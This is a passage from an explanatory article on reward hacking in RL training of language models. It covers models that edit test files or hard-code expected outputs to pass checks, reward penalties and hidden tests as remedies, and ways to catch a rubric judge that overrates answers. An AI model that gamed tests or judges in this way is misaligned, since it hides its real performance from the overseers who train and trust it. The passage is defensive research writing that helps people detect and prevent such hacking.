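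Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on that Qwen model. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems. This required an exact check of every example, but only once. Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for each detected hack brought cheating below 20% and let the model keep improving at the real task. Larger penalties worked better. Telling the model not to edit the tests also reduced cheating, but with the stricter wording the model solved no problems.

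Under GRPO, a penalty that leaves a hack with some reward has the same weakness as partial credit, because the hack still gets the largest possible advantage if every other answer in its group fails. The penalty favours honest work only when the group includes an honest answer that passes, so a detected hack should earn no more than a failure.

Hacks were easy to detect in Countdown-Code because every one involved editing a file, and a simple file comparison reveals the edit. An imperfect detector works best if its mistakes are unpredictable. In the earlier example, the model starts with 20% honest passes and 5% hacks on a question, and β = 0.2. If detected hacks earn nothing and the detector has a 10% chance of missing any given attempt, training reduces hacks to about 0.3% of answers. But if the detector always misses the same tenth of hacks, those hacks grow from 0.5% to 2.4% of answers.

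For code, a designer can keep some tests out of the reward and run them separately. A program that passes the visible tests by storing their expected outputs will usually fail the hidden ones. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a genuine attempt with a bug will usually fail them too, so they had another language model read the code and the tests to decide which failures were cheating. Its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial. Hidden tests also stop being independent evidence once their results count toward the reward, because training then selects for programs that pass them.

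For rubrics, the equivalent is a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family grade answers every 20 steps, and tracks how far the training judge overrates them. To reduce this overrating, it randomly omits some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for detecting when hacking begins. It builds known biases into a judge, so that the researchers can see when the judge's scores diverge from true quality.

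Running three top models as a panel is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. The method needs no second judge because the rubric's text contains information missing from the weak judge's verdicts. However, the method can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, such as the missing criterion for conciseness.
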